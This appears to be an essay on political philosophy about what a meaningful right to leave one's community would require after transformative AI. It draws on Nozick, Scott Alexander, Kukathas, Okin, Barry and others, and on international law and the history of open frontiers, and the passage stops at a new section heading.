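# What a real right to leave would require after transformative AI: a destination, a share of resources, and knowledge of the alternatives

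## What is a right of exit, and why build an AI-shaped future around it?

A right of exit is a person's right to leave a community and its authority without anyone stopping or punishing them. Liberal political philosophers invoke it when they ask how far a strict religious order or a commune may govern its own members. Some writers on the long-term future now give it a larger role. They imagine an order after advanced AI in which communities may live in almost any way they choose, and the main restriction is that no one may stop a person from leaving.

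Three centuries from now, a thirty-year-old woman might live in a sealed settlement of a few thousand people, whose founders wrote a charter that prescribes one faith and limits contact with outsiders. She has stopped believing and wants to leave. The wider society's law gives her that right, and no guard will stop her at the airlock. But machines do the settlement's work, so she has no trade and no savings. The settlement owns the ground, the power supply and the air, and other people own every other place she could go. Almost everything she knows about those places came from her childhood AI tutor, which the settlement's elders chose.

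Her settlement is the host community, meaning the one a person would be leaving. She lives after the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her case matters now because of the risk of lock-in, which means fixing a rule or value so firmly that later generations cannot in practice change it. If people lock in the rules of her world around the time transformative AI arrives, she will be unable to change them.

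### Why fix so little?

People disagree about what makes a good life, and may go on disagreeing however long they study it. This is a problem for any group that has the chance to write rules that would hold for thousands of years and wants to build institutions around its best account of a good life. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick listed more than thirty people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses and Gandhi, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Even if one could, today's designers would be unlikely to know what it was. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* recounts, Nozick compared such designers to cavemen planning together the best possible society for all time.

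An ordinary bad law does limited damage because people can repeal it. Lock-in removes that remedy, so a designer who might be wrong has a reason to make very little permanent. The permanent rules could be limited to a right of exit and a few basic rights, such as protections against killing, enslavement and conquest. Communities would decide everything else for themselves.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises a body of writing on the far future in which the path to the best outcomes is narrow and small errors risk permanent catastrophe. It argues that these writers pay too little attention to institutions, which can steer a society towards disaster or away from it, and that choosing institutions well may matter more than imagining the best end state. This is a reason to think about institutions in general, but it does not by itself favour exit over, for instance, voting.

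A community above the floor may still ban books, prescribe clothing or hold all property in common. If a critic asks what makes this tolerable for a member who hates it, the answer is that she can leave. Without a right of exit, a community could stay above the floor and still tyrannize its members in many small ways.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick worked the idea out in "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a thought experiment in which each person can imagine a world into existence, inhabitants included, and each inhabitant can then stay or imagine a different world and move there. A world is stable when none of its members can imagine another they would prefer and think would last. Nozick calls a stable world a utopia for the people in it, and since people want different things, there will be many such worlds.

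In this model, competition between associations means that the power to leave protects a member even if she never uses it. If an association gives her less than her marginal contribution, which is what the others gain from her presence, a rival association can offer her more and still come out ahead. The bidding stops when she receives her full marginal contribution.

Real people cannot imagine their neighbours into existence, so Nozick carried over as much of the model to the actual world as he could. The result is the framework, which, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, protects the independence of communities, their freedom to recruit, and the liberty of individuals to enter and leave. A community may impose rules that no libertarian would accept from a state. The central authority's few tasks are to stop communities from invading one another, settle the disputes they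 cannot settle peacefully, and enforce the individual's right to leave. Nozick thought the framework's voluntary character should be permanent and its details open to revision.

The framework is also supposed to teach people, over time, what nobody could have worked out in advance, as they try out communities and leave or change the ones that suit them badly. In a 1978 essay, Nozick treated Israel's kibbutzim as a fair test of how many people want socialism when they have a decent alternative, and noted that about six percent of the country's adults had chosen it.

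In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader argues that people's decision to stay in a community proves it is a utopia only if moving is no burden and nobody coerces them. Otherwise, they may stay because moving is too difficult or expensive, or because somebody forces them to, and the community will look as stable as one whose members judge it the best available. Nozick had seen part of this problem but mostly left it for others. Among the ways the actual world falls short of his model, he listed the cost of travel, the difficulty of finding out what other communities are like, and communities that keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

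### Scott Alexander's Archipelago

Forty years later, the blogger Scott Alexander arrived at a similar design from a different worry. His *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) starts from the idea that "live and let live" ignores how much a culture shapes the people in it. A cigarette billboard, for example, injures nobody directly, but it may lead more people to smoke. Yet if a government may act against such indirect harms, every faction can call its opponents' habits harmful, and they will fight again over whose way of life should rule. Alexander's solution is to apply toleration to communities rather than individuals.

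In the story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony has a charter that states its ideals and its system of government, which may be an absolute monarchy, and invites only people who share those ideals. Conservative Christians start one colony, Objectivists start another, and dieters start one that bans leaving an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

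A thin common government called UniGov sits over all of them. It commands a joint military to defeat any community that attacks another, and it restrains communities whose pollution damages the rest. It protects each community's choice of how much outside media to let in. It also taxes people who take an expensive education from one community and then move somewhere cheaper. Its most important task is to look after children, who may grow up at odds with the community their parents chose. At a minimum, it must guarantee them free movement, with free passage out and a capital open to everyone. Alexander thinks this is not enough for a child, so UniGov adds strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class about the other communities.

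Alexander concedes that the real world lacks the archipelago's great advantage, a vast frontier of unsettled land. He also concedes that people who already have exit rights rarely use them for the reasons the theory predicts. An American can get a passport cheaply, or drive to a state with different taxes and gun laws, but few move for political reasons. Alexander attributes this to property, friends, family and jobs.

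Space might restore the frontier. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a utopian vision of expansion into space in which "everyone and their robot" sets up a different sort of society, which it suggests calling "galactic anarchy". The essay links this vision to Nozick through his "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack. It raises concerns about what happens in space without even that much government. A would-be leaver also has to worry about whether any of the new frontier will still be unclaimed when she gets there.

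### What transformative AI could change

Nozick and Alexander could both assume that a newcomer who owned nothing could still work. That may stop being true. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an overview from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, predicts that human labour will become worthless soon after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially all the work people do).

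The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a more exact and less drastic picture. In his model, computing power (compute) can eventually do all economically valuable work, and a worker's wage settles at the value of the compute that it would take to replace her. Write H for the compute needed to reproduce everything humans do, and Q for the compute the economy actually runs on. Labour's share of income in the long run is then roughly

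H / (Q + H)

Workers receive half of all income when Q equals H and a thousandth when Q is 999 times H, although their wages need not have fallen. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

That condition matters a good deal to someone who wants to leave, because she needs land and energy as well as compute. If land and energy are also scarce, their price could rise with the wealth of the people who own the machines while her wage stays flat. The argument therefore requires only that a newcomer's earnings buy a shrinking share of what is for sale, not that labour becomes worthless.

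Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, disputes the forecast for jobs. He argues that as people get richer, they want things that are not commodities, such as relationships, status and exclusivity, and that this demand will bring the human element back into production. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers arguments for a lasting labour share and concludes that it will probably still approach zero, though the paper takes no position on absolute wages. It adds that a few top entertainers might keep labour's total share up while typical wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. Nobody can settle this yet, but the jobs Imas describes depend on relationships and standing, and a stranger from a closed settlement would arrive with little of either.

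Cheap machine labour would also weaken the pressure that exit puts on a host community. Alexander expects oppressors to relent because they need people to work in their factories, and in Nozick's model, communities bid for a member based on what she contributes. When machines do the work, a community loses little output when a member leaves. It might still want her for her company or her faith, but if she has lost her faith, a community that valued her for it has no obvious reason to bargain with her.

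The next change concerns resources. Forethought points out that almost all the resources anyone can ever use lie outside the solar system, so decisions about who owns them are "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen". The scramble could begin within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the danger that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could grab unowned resources there. That country or company could end up with more power than the rest of the world combined. If whoever seizes resources first can keep them permanently, the frontier will close before most of the people who might have used it are born.

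Nozick's own theory of property would give those latecomers limited help. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, a person can justly complain about other people's acquisitions only if those acquisitions leave her worse off on balance, compared with a rather low baseline, so she can't justly complain merely because nothing is left for her to claim.

People can still choose to prevent permanent and complete ownership of space resources. Forethought suggests pushing for a shared understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that would make seizing them clearly illegal, or designing a better system of allocation in advance. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources and some people buy up others' galaxies. The critique approves of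 the scenario overall, but argues that the rich come out ahead in it only because people can trade their cosmic claims for assets on Earth, and that "tradability is a design choice". The critique and the scenario differ on what the rules should be, but both accept that rules made early could last.

The last change is in what people know, though this part of the argument rests more on conjecture than on data. AI systems may come to supply most of a person's information about the world outside her community. Forethought hopes for AI advisers that don't flatter their users and that nudge them towards acting well, at least on the most important questions. An adviser with that much influence could also nudge a user towards staying in her community. Alexander lets each community decide how much contact it has with the others, which in 2014 meant keeping out broadcasts and television sets. A community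 that picks its members' AI adviser would control much more, including the answers to questions they ask in private.

Forethought thinks AI could do enormous good or enormous harm to people's ability to think clearly, and it wants tools for fact-checking and forecasting to be widely used. An honest AI adviser might tell the woman in the settlement more about other places than any traveller could. Whether she gets one depends largely on who controls the system she talks to.

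To make use of a right to leave, a person needs a destination, either an existing community with a duty to admit her or unclaimed space where she can help to found a new one. She needs enough land, energy or compute to live on when she arrives. She also needs to know that other ways of life exist and that she can reach them. Meeting these needs takes resources that other people want for other purposes. This is the basis for the claim that whoever guarantees exit must also choose an allocation rule, which settles who may use which resources, now and later. If the claim is right, even a scheme meant to settle almost nothing has to include a view about distributive justice.

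## When is a person really free to leave?

The woman in the settlement needs a destination, resources and knowledge to be free to leave only if permission alone is not enough. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks it is enough. In his view, she is already free to leave because nobody may stop her, and her poor prospects outside are a separate matter.

She has a formal right of exit, which only forbids others to hold her back. With an effective right of exit, she could actually leave, because somebody would also have secured the means to do so. Political philosophers have argued since the 1990s about which of the two rights a free society owes its members, mostly with religious and cultural minorities in mind. The clearest disagreement is between Kukathas and the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin.

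### Kukathas and Okin

Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities, each with authority over its own members, in "a sea of mutual toleration". His book *The Liberal Archipelago* appeared in 2003, eleven years before Scott Alexander's essay. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) reconstructs his argument. In this reconstruction, the society's basic principle is freedom of association, which implies the freedom to dissociate. The right to leave is therefore inalienable, and it holds whether or not a community recognises it. It is also the individual's "only fundamental right", because every other right either derives from it or depends on the community granting it. Other theorists of cultural diversity, such as Bhikhu Parekh and Will Kymlicka, agree that people need a right of exit as protection against oppressive groups, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking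 that this right is all they need.

He does not base the right on the value of choosing one's own life. Many cultures put little weight on autonomy, and he observes that even people who prize it owe much of what they cherish to whim or accident. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, Norton (2021) highlights a fisherman whose interest may lie in shielding his worldview from challenge rather than in challenging it himself. Freedom of association is valuable to this man too, because it lets him live by beliefs he never chose.

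On one view, people can be free to leave however much they would lose by it, because preventing someone from doing something differs from attaching a loss to it. A chief executive would lose a fortune by resigning, but nobody would call her a captive of the firm. And if large losses made people unfree, a community could take away its members' freedom just by treating them well, since they would then have more to lose. A post on the economics site Econlib applies this reasoning to Amish women, who live under intense social pressure and very patriarchal marriage customs. The writer considers them just as free as other American women because the law allows them to leave, but insists that keeping them in by threats of violence would be a terrible crime.

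In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin replies that the people with the strongest reasons to leave are the least able to. In the groups she has in mind, girls often get less schooling than boys, marry early, find it hard to divorce, and grow up learning that their role is to serve. These practices give them reasons to leave and also make them less able to do so. The chief executive is a poor comparison because her firm did not raise her, pick her husband or keep her out of school. Okin (1998) had already explained in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that defenders of illiberal groups tend to miss this because they neglect the household, where children first form a sense of who they are and what they can do.

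Kukathas reasonably asks in reply who will supply the missing schooling and property. They would need the power to enter communities, overrule parents and rewrite the rules of inheritance, and that power may be more dangerous than the elders'. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, takes this worry seriously. Her main example is the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. After allegations of forced under-age marriage and rape, officials removed 439 children and young women from its Texas ranch, in some cases against the women's expressed wishes. Ben-Porath argues that robust exit rights can leave a community with little control over its own culture, and can sacrifice members who want to belong for the sake of those who want to leave.

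She also criticizes the bare legal right to leave, calling it little more than lip service. Many of the sect's "lost boys", young men who had left it, went through unemployment and substance abuse, and their example may discourage other boys from leaving. She proposes keeping exit rights narrow and adding "entrance paths", which would help adults who leave find work and a place in civic life.

Okin could answer that holding back is also a policy choice. If outsiders enforce only the formal right to leave, they confirm the authority of whoever already runs the group, and leaving remains easier for its men than for its women.

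Part of this dispute is over the word "free" and doesn't need to be settled. It is more useful to ask what the right of exit is for. In schemes like Nozick's and Alexander's, it has to make harsh local rules tolerable for the members who hate them, and it can't do that for a member who is unable to leave. Kukathas may be right that the woman at the airlock is free in his sense, but this gives her no better reason to accept the elders' rule. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat reach a similar verdict from Kukathas's own starting point. They share his aim of protecting freedom of conscience, but conclude that a right against coercion falls short of it unless people also have the capabilities to leave. Even Michael Otsuka's suggestion that hierarchical societies might count as legitimate, discussed in Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), is about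 societies with viable exit.

### Which costs should worry us?

Nobody can guarantee that a person who leaves will lose nothing. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture. So anyone who wants an effective right to leave has to say which obstacles undermine it.

On the British political philosopher Brian Barry's account of opportunity, illiteracy or poverty can take away a member's opportunity to leave, but piety does not. In *Theories of Group Rights*, Barry at first seems to side with Kukathas, because he attacks Parekh's claim that a course of action is no opportunity for someone who lacks the capacity, cultural disposition or cultural knowledge to take it. He traces the word "opportunity" to Portunus, the god of harbours. Sailors had the opportunity to leave port when wind and tide were right, even if a bad omen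 kept them at home. But he allows that the same tide might be an opportunity for one ship and not for another, depending on build and rigging. He also says that literacy and a public library give a person the opportunity to read widely, even if her sect forbids every book except the Bible.

Barry would let a church set almost any rules, provided that expulsion is the worst it can do to those who disobey, and that people who leave or are expelled do not suffer "gratuitous losses". In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the book behind that chapter, he sorts the costs of exit by whether a group may impose them. Some are intrinsic, as when an excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, for which no government could compensate her. Others are associative, because they result from other people using their own freedom, as when old friends stop asking her to dinner. External costs are those the group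 has no right to impose, as when church members who employ her sack her for leaving the faith. Barry holds the community to blame only for external costs, and thinks the state should prevent them.

He criticises writers who praise exit without asking whether people can use it. He compares their position to the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let a German prince's subjects emigrate if they would not accept his religion. They first had to pay off their debts to him, which could be economically impossible. *Enabling Exit* (2020) proposes that religious associations try to deal with such burdens in advance by giving a contract to people who work for them, live in them or donate money to them. The contract would publicise the right to leave and give members a basis for contesting the terms.

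If the settlement kept the woman's belongings or cut off her air when she gave notice, it would be imposing an external cost. Yet the elders did not cause every other habitable place to be owned or her labour to be nearly worthless. Barry's categories help identify whom to blame, but they are less useful for deciding who should pay when the community has done nothing wrong and the person leaving still has nowhere to go.

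The legal philosopher Leslie Green doubts that a right to exit would be enough, even if somebody paid for people to leave. In a 1995 essay on internal minorities, the minorities inside minority groups, such as dissenters in a small religious community, he argued that leaving a religion or culture is risky and disorienting, so staying does not show that people have given up their other rights. Green's *Rights of Exit* (1998) responds to Kukathas's reply that people can freely assume large risks. It grants this, but asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving one's country that members need no rights besides exit. Few people think that permission to emigrate excuses a government for silencing its citizens. The comparison is even closer in the sealed settlement, because a woman who leaves the community also leaves the only ground and air she has. If Green is right, the minimal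 scheme needs its floor of basic rights however generously it funds exit.

William Galston, an American political theorist, comes closest to fully specifying when a person is free to leave. Like Kukathas, he cares more about protecting diversity than about promoting autonomy. Ben-Porath quotes his view that exit rights, "suitably understood", together with the basic rights of citizenship, will usually be enough. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he explains that a person with such exit rights must know that there are alternatives to the life she is living, be able to assess them, and be free of brainwashing and other psychological coercion. She must also be fit to take part in at least one other way of life, so that she can function after she leaves.

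These are demanding conditions for Galston to set, since, as Ben-Porath notes, he also rejects schooling meant to make children autonomous. It is not obvious how a child could learn to assess other ways of life without gaining some autonomy. Galston also asks for fitness but doesn't mention land, energy or savings. That omission mattered less in 2002, and he presumably made it because he, like Nozick, could assume that a newcomer would find work. Where that assumption fails, a person could meet all four conditions and still have nothing to live on. Karl Widerquist offers the kind of condition that is missing, arguing that a person needs a certain minimum of resources before she can really refuse other people's terms.

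### What exit does for people who stay

Many members will never leave, but a right of exit may still protect them, as in Nozick's model, so long as the people in charge believe they might go.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. In *Exit Left* (2017), Taylor finds two theses in Hirschman about how exit affects voice. The famous one is that easy exit weakens voice. When public schools get worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the public schools lose the people who would have fought hardest to improve them. Hirschman saw the same thing in American inner cities after desegregation, when middle-class black families could move out and the neighbourhoods lost some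 of their most active residents. The other thesis, which readers tend to forget, is that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave.

Taylor applies the second thesis to republican political theory, a tradition (unrelated to the American party) that defines freedom as the absence of domination. In Philip Pettit's definition, one person dominates another if he can interfere in certain of her choices at will and with impunity. He need not interfere, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Taylor's recurring example is marriage. If divorce is easy, shelters exist and a wife could find work, a husband who knows this has a reason to listen to her complaints, and she may never have to leave.

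Hirschman's two theses fit together if we suppose that exit starts out impossible for everyone and steadily becomes easier. At first only the best-placed members can leave. When they do, the group loses their voices and its most vulnerable members become less secure. If exit keeps getting easier, even the most vulnerable can leave or credibly threaten to, and their security improves again, perhaps beyond where it started. Taylor concludes that governments should make exit easier by funding better information, relocation vouchers or a basic income. He is wary of strengthening voice directly, for example through compulsory works councils, because officials and others could abuse the discretion this gives them.

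The dip in the middle should worry anyone designing a guarantee, because a scheme that helped only the confident and well informed to leave could make life worse for everyone else in the community. A response to the legal scholar Ilya Somin, published by the London think tank IEA (2021), raises the same problem for whole countries, where emigration may take away the people and money that might have changed a bad regime. The evidence for the later improvement is thin. Taylor cites a 2013 Stanford study in which poor pupils at American charter schools made more progress in reading and maths than their counterparts at traditional public schools. Those pupils had moved, but his argument also requires gains for those who could have moved and did not.

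According to Taylor, exit restrains the powerful only if it is legal, it is affordable, and the would-be abuser loses something when people leave. Transformative AI threatens the last condition most directly, since elders who rely on machines may be glad to see a doubter go. *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (Buchanan 1996) describes competitive federalism, the theory that the prospect of exit limits political control over individuals. Taylor's version works best when tax revenue leaves with the taxpayer. Similarly, a share of resources that the woman could take with her would support her outside and give the elders, who would lose it if she left, a reason to treat her well.

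Who else can leave, and with how much, also matters. *'I'm Outta Here'*, an article on exit and non-domination, argues that making exit easier helps against domination only under certain conditions, because one person's easier exit can increase another's dependence. In a society where women can't find paid work, for example, a law that made divorce simple and abolished support payments would free the husband and put the wife further in his power. Rich people can likewise threaten to move abroad unless lawmakers give them the taxes they want. The article's rule of thumb is that where power is unequal, exit should be harder for the stronger party. Swedish inheritance law does something like this by reserving half of a parent's estate for the children, whatever the will says. An adult daughter can abandon her parents' religion without fear of disinheritance because the law limits how completely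 her parents can cut ties with her.

Kevin Carson, an anarchist writer, objects to relying on exit alone. He argued in 2025 that however decentralised a society is, some things, such as a workplace or a local power grid, need a single policy. If the people who depend on them have no voice, the owner decides and everyone else can "submit or leave". The settlement's air supply is an obvious case. Carson is arguing against right-wing enthusiasts for exit, and Taylor would say that credible exit gives people a voice without any formal vote. But that is true only if the elders mind when people leave, which is in doubt.

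### A simple model

Some numbers help to show how the parts of an effective right depend on one another. The model here is only an illustration, with invented figures, and comes from none of the writers above. Call a person's fallback value how good she expects life to be if she leaves, after counting the costs and the chance of failure:

fallback value = q × V − c

Here q is her estimate of the chance that leaving will succeed, V is the value of her life at the destination with whatever share of resources she has there, and c is the cost of going. A failed attempt is worth 0 before subtracting the cost. She will leave if her fallback value is higher than the value of her current life. Elders who knew these values could therefore let her life get as bad as her fallback value, but no worse, without losing her.

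| Her situation | q | V | c | Fallback value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, share and knowledge all in place | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Nobody will admit her, and she knows it | 0 | 100 | 20 | −20 |
| A destination, but almost nothing to live on | 0.9 | 15 | 20 | −6.5 |
| Everything in place, but she thinks she will probably fail | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | −10 |
| The same doubts, with a share that doubles V | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

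The elders have to offer her a life worth at least 70 to keep her when she has a destination, a share of resources and knowledge of the alternatives. If any one of these is missing, they could keep her even by offering a life worth nothing.

Because the formula multiplies q by V, raising one does little when the other is low. Doubling V adds 90 to the fallback value of a woman who is confident of success, but only 10 if she thinks her chance is one in ten. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 80 if a decent life awaits her, but only 12 if she would arrive with almost nothing. A guarantor (the body or AI system that enforces the right) could easily waste most of its budget by spending it all on one of the two. Enforcing the formal right removes the guard from the airlock, which may raise q and lower c, but it does not change V.

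In the formula, q is the chance of success she believes she would have if she left, and she could be wrong. In the fourth row, her true chance may be 0.9, but she stays because her childhood tutor taught her that outsiders starve. A woman who makes the opposite mistake, believing her chance is 0.9 when it is 0.1, will leave and probably fail. A woman's bargaining power at home depends on what the elders think she believes, which they can guess fairly well because they chose her tutor.

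The model treats failure as a single outcome, but a woman whom the elders bring back might face years of punishment. It also leaves out what other people do, although a friend who has already left could raise both her chance of success and the value of the life she would find. Finally, it assumes that she makes this calculation at all, whereas *Enabling Exit* says that leaving can be close to "unthinkable" for members.

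Love of home and family is the hardest thing to fit into the formula. One could add it to c, along with the other distress that *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) warns exit can bring to group members. But then a loving mother and a locked door would both count toward c in the same way, and a guarantor told to lower c would have as much reason to loosen a woman's ties to her mother as to unlock the door. Two women in the settlement might have the same low fallback value, one because she could not bear to lose her parents and the other because the settlement owns the air. Only the second woman has a complaint that land, energy or information could answer.

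## Where could a leaver go?

International law already contains the gap that would trap the woman in the settlement. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts, monitors the treaty. Its *General Comment 27, Freedom of movement* (1999) interprets the freedom to leave broadly. It says that a state normally has to issue the passports its citizens need, and may not make departure depend on why they are going or how long they will be away. It also objects to excessive passport fees, to rules that make an applicant get supporting statements from her employer or family, and to officials who punish applicants by expelling their children from school.

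But no country has a general duty to let her in. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 15, The position of aliens under the Covenant* (1986) confirms that the treaty gives foreigners no right to enter or live in a country, and that each state in principle decides whom to admit. Exceptions can arise when a refusal would mean inhuman treatment or would split a family. Everyone may also enter their own country, which can include one where they have close and lasting ties but no citizenship. Outside these cases, every country she asks could refuse her without breaking the treaty.

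### Who has to let her in?

The American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman defends this difference between leaving and entering. Like Kukathas, he bases the right to leave on freedom of association, and he compares a state that won't let its citizens leave to a husband who forces his wife to stay married. But he argues that the same freedom lets a state turn newcomers away, much as no particular man has to marry a divorced woman.

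Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, replies that a merely formal right to leave does very little to make a government's power escapable. In his view, states that exclude emigrants by building walls, posting armed guards and sending people back are helping to keep those people under their rulers, not merely declining to aid them. He compares this to American slavery, in which a master's power depended partly on outsiders who would catch a runaway and return him.

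Sharp concludes from this that states jointly owe each person at least one decent place to go, though not entry to whichever country they like. An offer from North Korea would not count. He thinks a good system would go further by offering a range of destinations and keeping families together. It might also match people with countries according to how each ranks the other.

Sharp's argument applies to the settlement's neighbours jointly if, between them, they own every habitable place, but it is less convincing for each neighbour separately. A convent of forty nuns that had to accept every applicant would soon stop being a convent, and the scheme exists partly so that convents can exist. If the neighbours share the duty to take in a leaver, each can also easily leave it to the others, so the guarantor would need a rule for deciding who must take her if nobody volunteers.

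Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* requires only one place, the open capital, to admit people who leave their colony. In his example, conservative Christian colonists have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. The common government would fly her out the next day. Any other colony could refuse her. Alexander presents the capital as an inoffensive option for people with nowhere particular in mind.

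One open city, such as the capital, is enough to give every leaver a destination, even if she leaves alone. But if no other colony wants her, her fallback is only as good as life in the capital. If the capital became a crowded camp for people nobody else would take, the elders at home could treat her worse without losing her. Several open cities under different managers would be safer than one and would suit more people. For example, a woman who has left one strict faith for another may not want to live in a city designed to be acceptable to everyone.

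### Founding a new place or keeping an old one

Alexander's other offer, a ship for any group big enough to start a self-sustaining colony, gives people more say over where they end up. In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic doubts that it would work. If anyone can start a new island, the critic argues, people will do so whenever they face a punishment or lose an argument, until most islands hold one or two people. Yet a colony that makes everything it uses needs many workers, and people may put up with oppression in a large colony because it produces the goods they want.

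These two predictions are in tension, and the second depends on human labour. A small group with capable machines might make nearly everything it needs, so transformative AI could let much smaller groups leave, provided they own some machines.

A founder also has to find companions, and in a closed settlement this may be the most dangerous part. If she tries to recruit a hundred shipmates, any one of them could report her, a risk she wouldn't take by slipping out alone.

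Other people would rather keep the life they have. Some people who expect superintelligence have proposed a "right to normalcy", a moral right to go on living an ordinary life in a biological body on Earth. Those who wanted something stranger would pursue it around distant stars. The leaver would stay at home while the rest of civilisation moved away, and everyone else would give up little because Earth holds such a small share of the usable resources.

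Normal life is hard to preserve because it includes change. An economy that grew by 2% a year, which is ordinary today, would be about 400 million times larger after a thousand years. Someone would have to decide how much change still counts as normal, and whoever decided that would in effect govern the place.

Children are a harder problem. Discussions of the idea often turn to North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. Its inhabitants have driven visitors off with arrows, and India forbids outsiders to approach. A girl born there who would prefer life elsewhere has no practical way to learn about it or get there.

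*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes a far more remote reserve. "Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly making itself more intelligent, which the writer expects to end in disaster. The essay asks anyone who starts such a process to give every living person the option to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, apart from whatever AI is needed to enforce the ban. Settlers would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing outside could affect them, and they probably couldn't see out. Ideally, each person would be asked as they were before AGI, so that no machine could have talked them into an answer.

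The essay accepts that if people in this galaxy turned to fascism or mass torture, nobody would step in. The first settlers would have chosen that risk, but their great-grandchildren would be born into a host community the size of a galaxy with no way out. The founders of the woman's sealed settlement may themselves have left somewhere else to live as they pleased. One variant ends the ban after 100 or 1,000 years, but this would help a dissenter leave only if the isolation ended too.

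People who couldn't leave the reserve would still have a complaint, however large it was. Sharp imagines a world with one enormous country, Macroland, and a few tiny ones. A ban on leaving Macroland would hardly reduce its people's choice of where to live, but he thinks it would wrong them, because people have a special interest in being able to leave the territory of the state that rules them. The same would apply to the AI-free galaxy if no one could leave it.

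### What did open land do for the people who stayed?

For much of history, some people could leave for land that no government controlled, and scholars have argued about how this affected the way rulers treated those who stayed. In a 1970 article on the causes of slavery and serfdom, the economist Evsey Domar argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working, but never all three. A free peasant with free land nearby can farm it and keep the whole crop, so he won't work for a landlord who offers him less. The landlord can then live off peasants only if the government stops them from leaving.

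Domar's main case was Russia. In the 1550s, Moscow conquered the khanates of Kazan and Astrakhan, and peasants began to leave the centre for new land to the south and east. The state supported its cavalrymen by granting them estates, which were worth little without people to farm them. So it restricted the peasants' right to move, and in 1649 it bound them to their lords for good, with no time limit on recovering runaways. Open land had made the right to leave more valuable to peasants, but landowners also stood to lose more from it, and the state sided with the landowners.

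The pattern does not hold everywhere, as Domar knew. After the Black Death, England had plenty of land and few workers, but serfdom died out. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that such differences depended on the relative power of lords and peasants. In 2011, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky published a model in which scarce labour has two opposing effects. It makes each worker more valuable to a master, who then has more reason to coerce him, but it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes them harder to hold. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested this with data from 1757 on more than 11,000 Bohemian serf villages and found that, on balance, more land per worker led to more coercion.

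If a guarantor opens a destination before it can enforce the formal right to leave, communities may respond by stopping their members from leaving. Transformative AI makes this less likely where elders no longer need workers, though elders who want worshippers might still stop members from leaving.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro came closer to Alexander's optimism. His circumscription theory, also from 1970, holds that early states arose where the losers of wars had nowhere to go. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move elsewhere in the forest. But in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, between desert, mountains and sea, the losers had to stay and pay tribute, and the winners built larger and larger governments to rule them.

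Later archaeology has complicated this contrast. Researchers have mapped large settlements with causeways and canals in the Bolivian Amazon, where the theory predicts small villages. States may also have formed for reasons that had little to do with trapping people. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring (2023) found that states in ancient southern Iraq were more likely to form where a river had shifted away and farmers needed shared canals. This suggests that people sometimes accepted government because it organised something they needed.

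In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the taxes, forced labour and wars of lowland kingdoms. On his account, they also chose ways of life that made them hard to rule, such as moving their fields often and growing root crops that a tax collector could not easily find or seize. The historian Victor Lieberman objected that the evidence for flight on this scale is thin. He argued that steep land favours scattered farming anyway, and pointed to similar societies in the interior of Borneo, which had no comparable kingdoms to escape from. Scott thought the hills had largely stopped being a refuge since the Second World War, as roads and aircraft brought governments into them.

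The best measurements of how emigration affects the people who stay come from Sweden. Severe frosts in the 1860s drove more people to the United States from some districts than others, especially where a port was easy to reach, and more followed over the next decades. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019), whom Sharp cites, used these differences to measure the effects of emigration. In districts that lost more people as a result of the frosts and access to ports, those who remained were more likely to join the labour movement and go on strike, and local governments spent more on welfare.

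This is good evidence for Taylor's premise that other people's ability to leave can help those who stay. But it comes from a place where employers needed workers and emigrants had a country willing to admit them. Much of the land available to those emigrants was land that American governments had taken from Native Americans, and few other frontiers in history were empty either.

### Seasteads and Próspera

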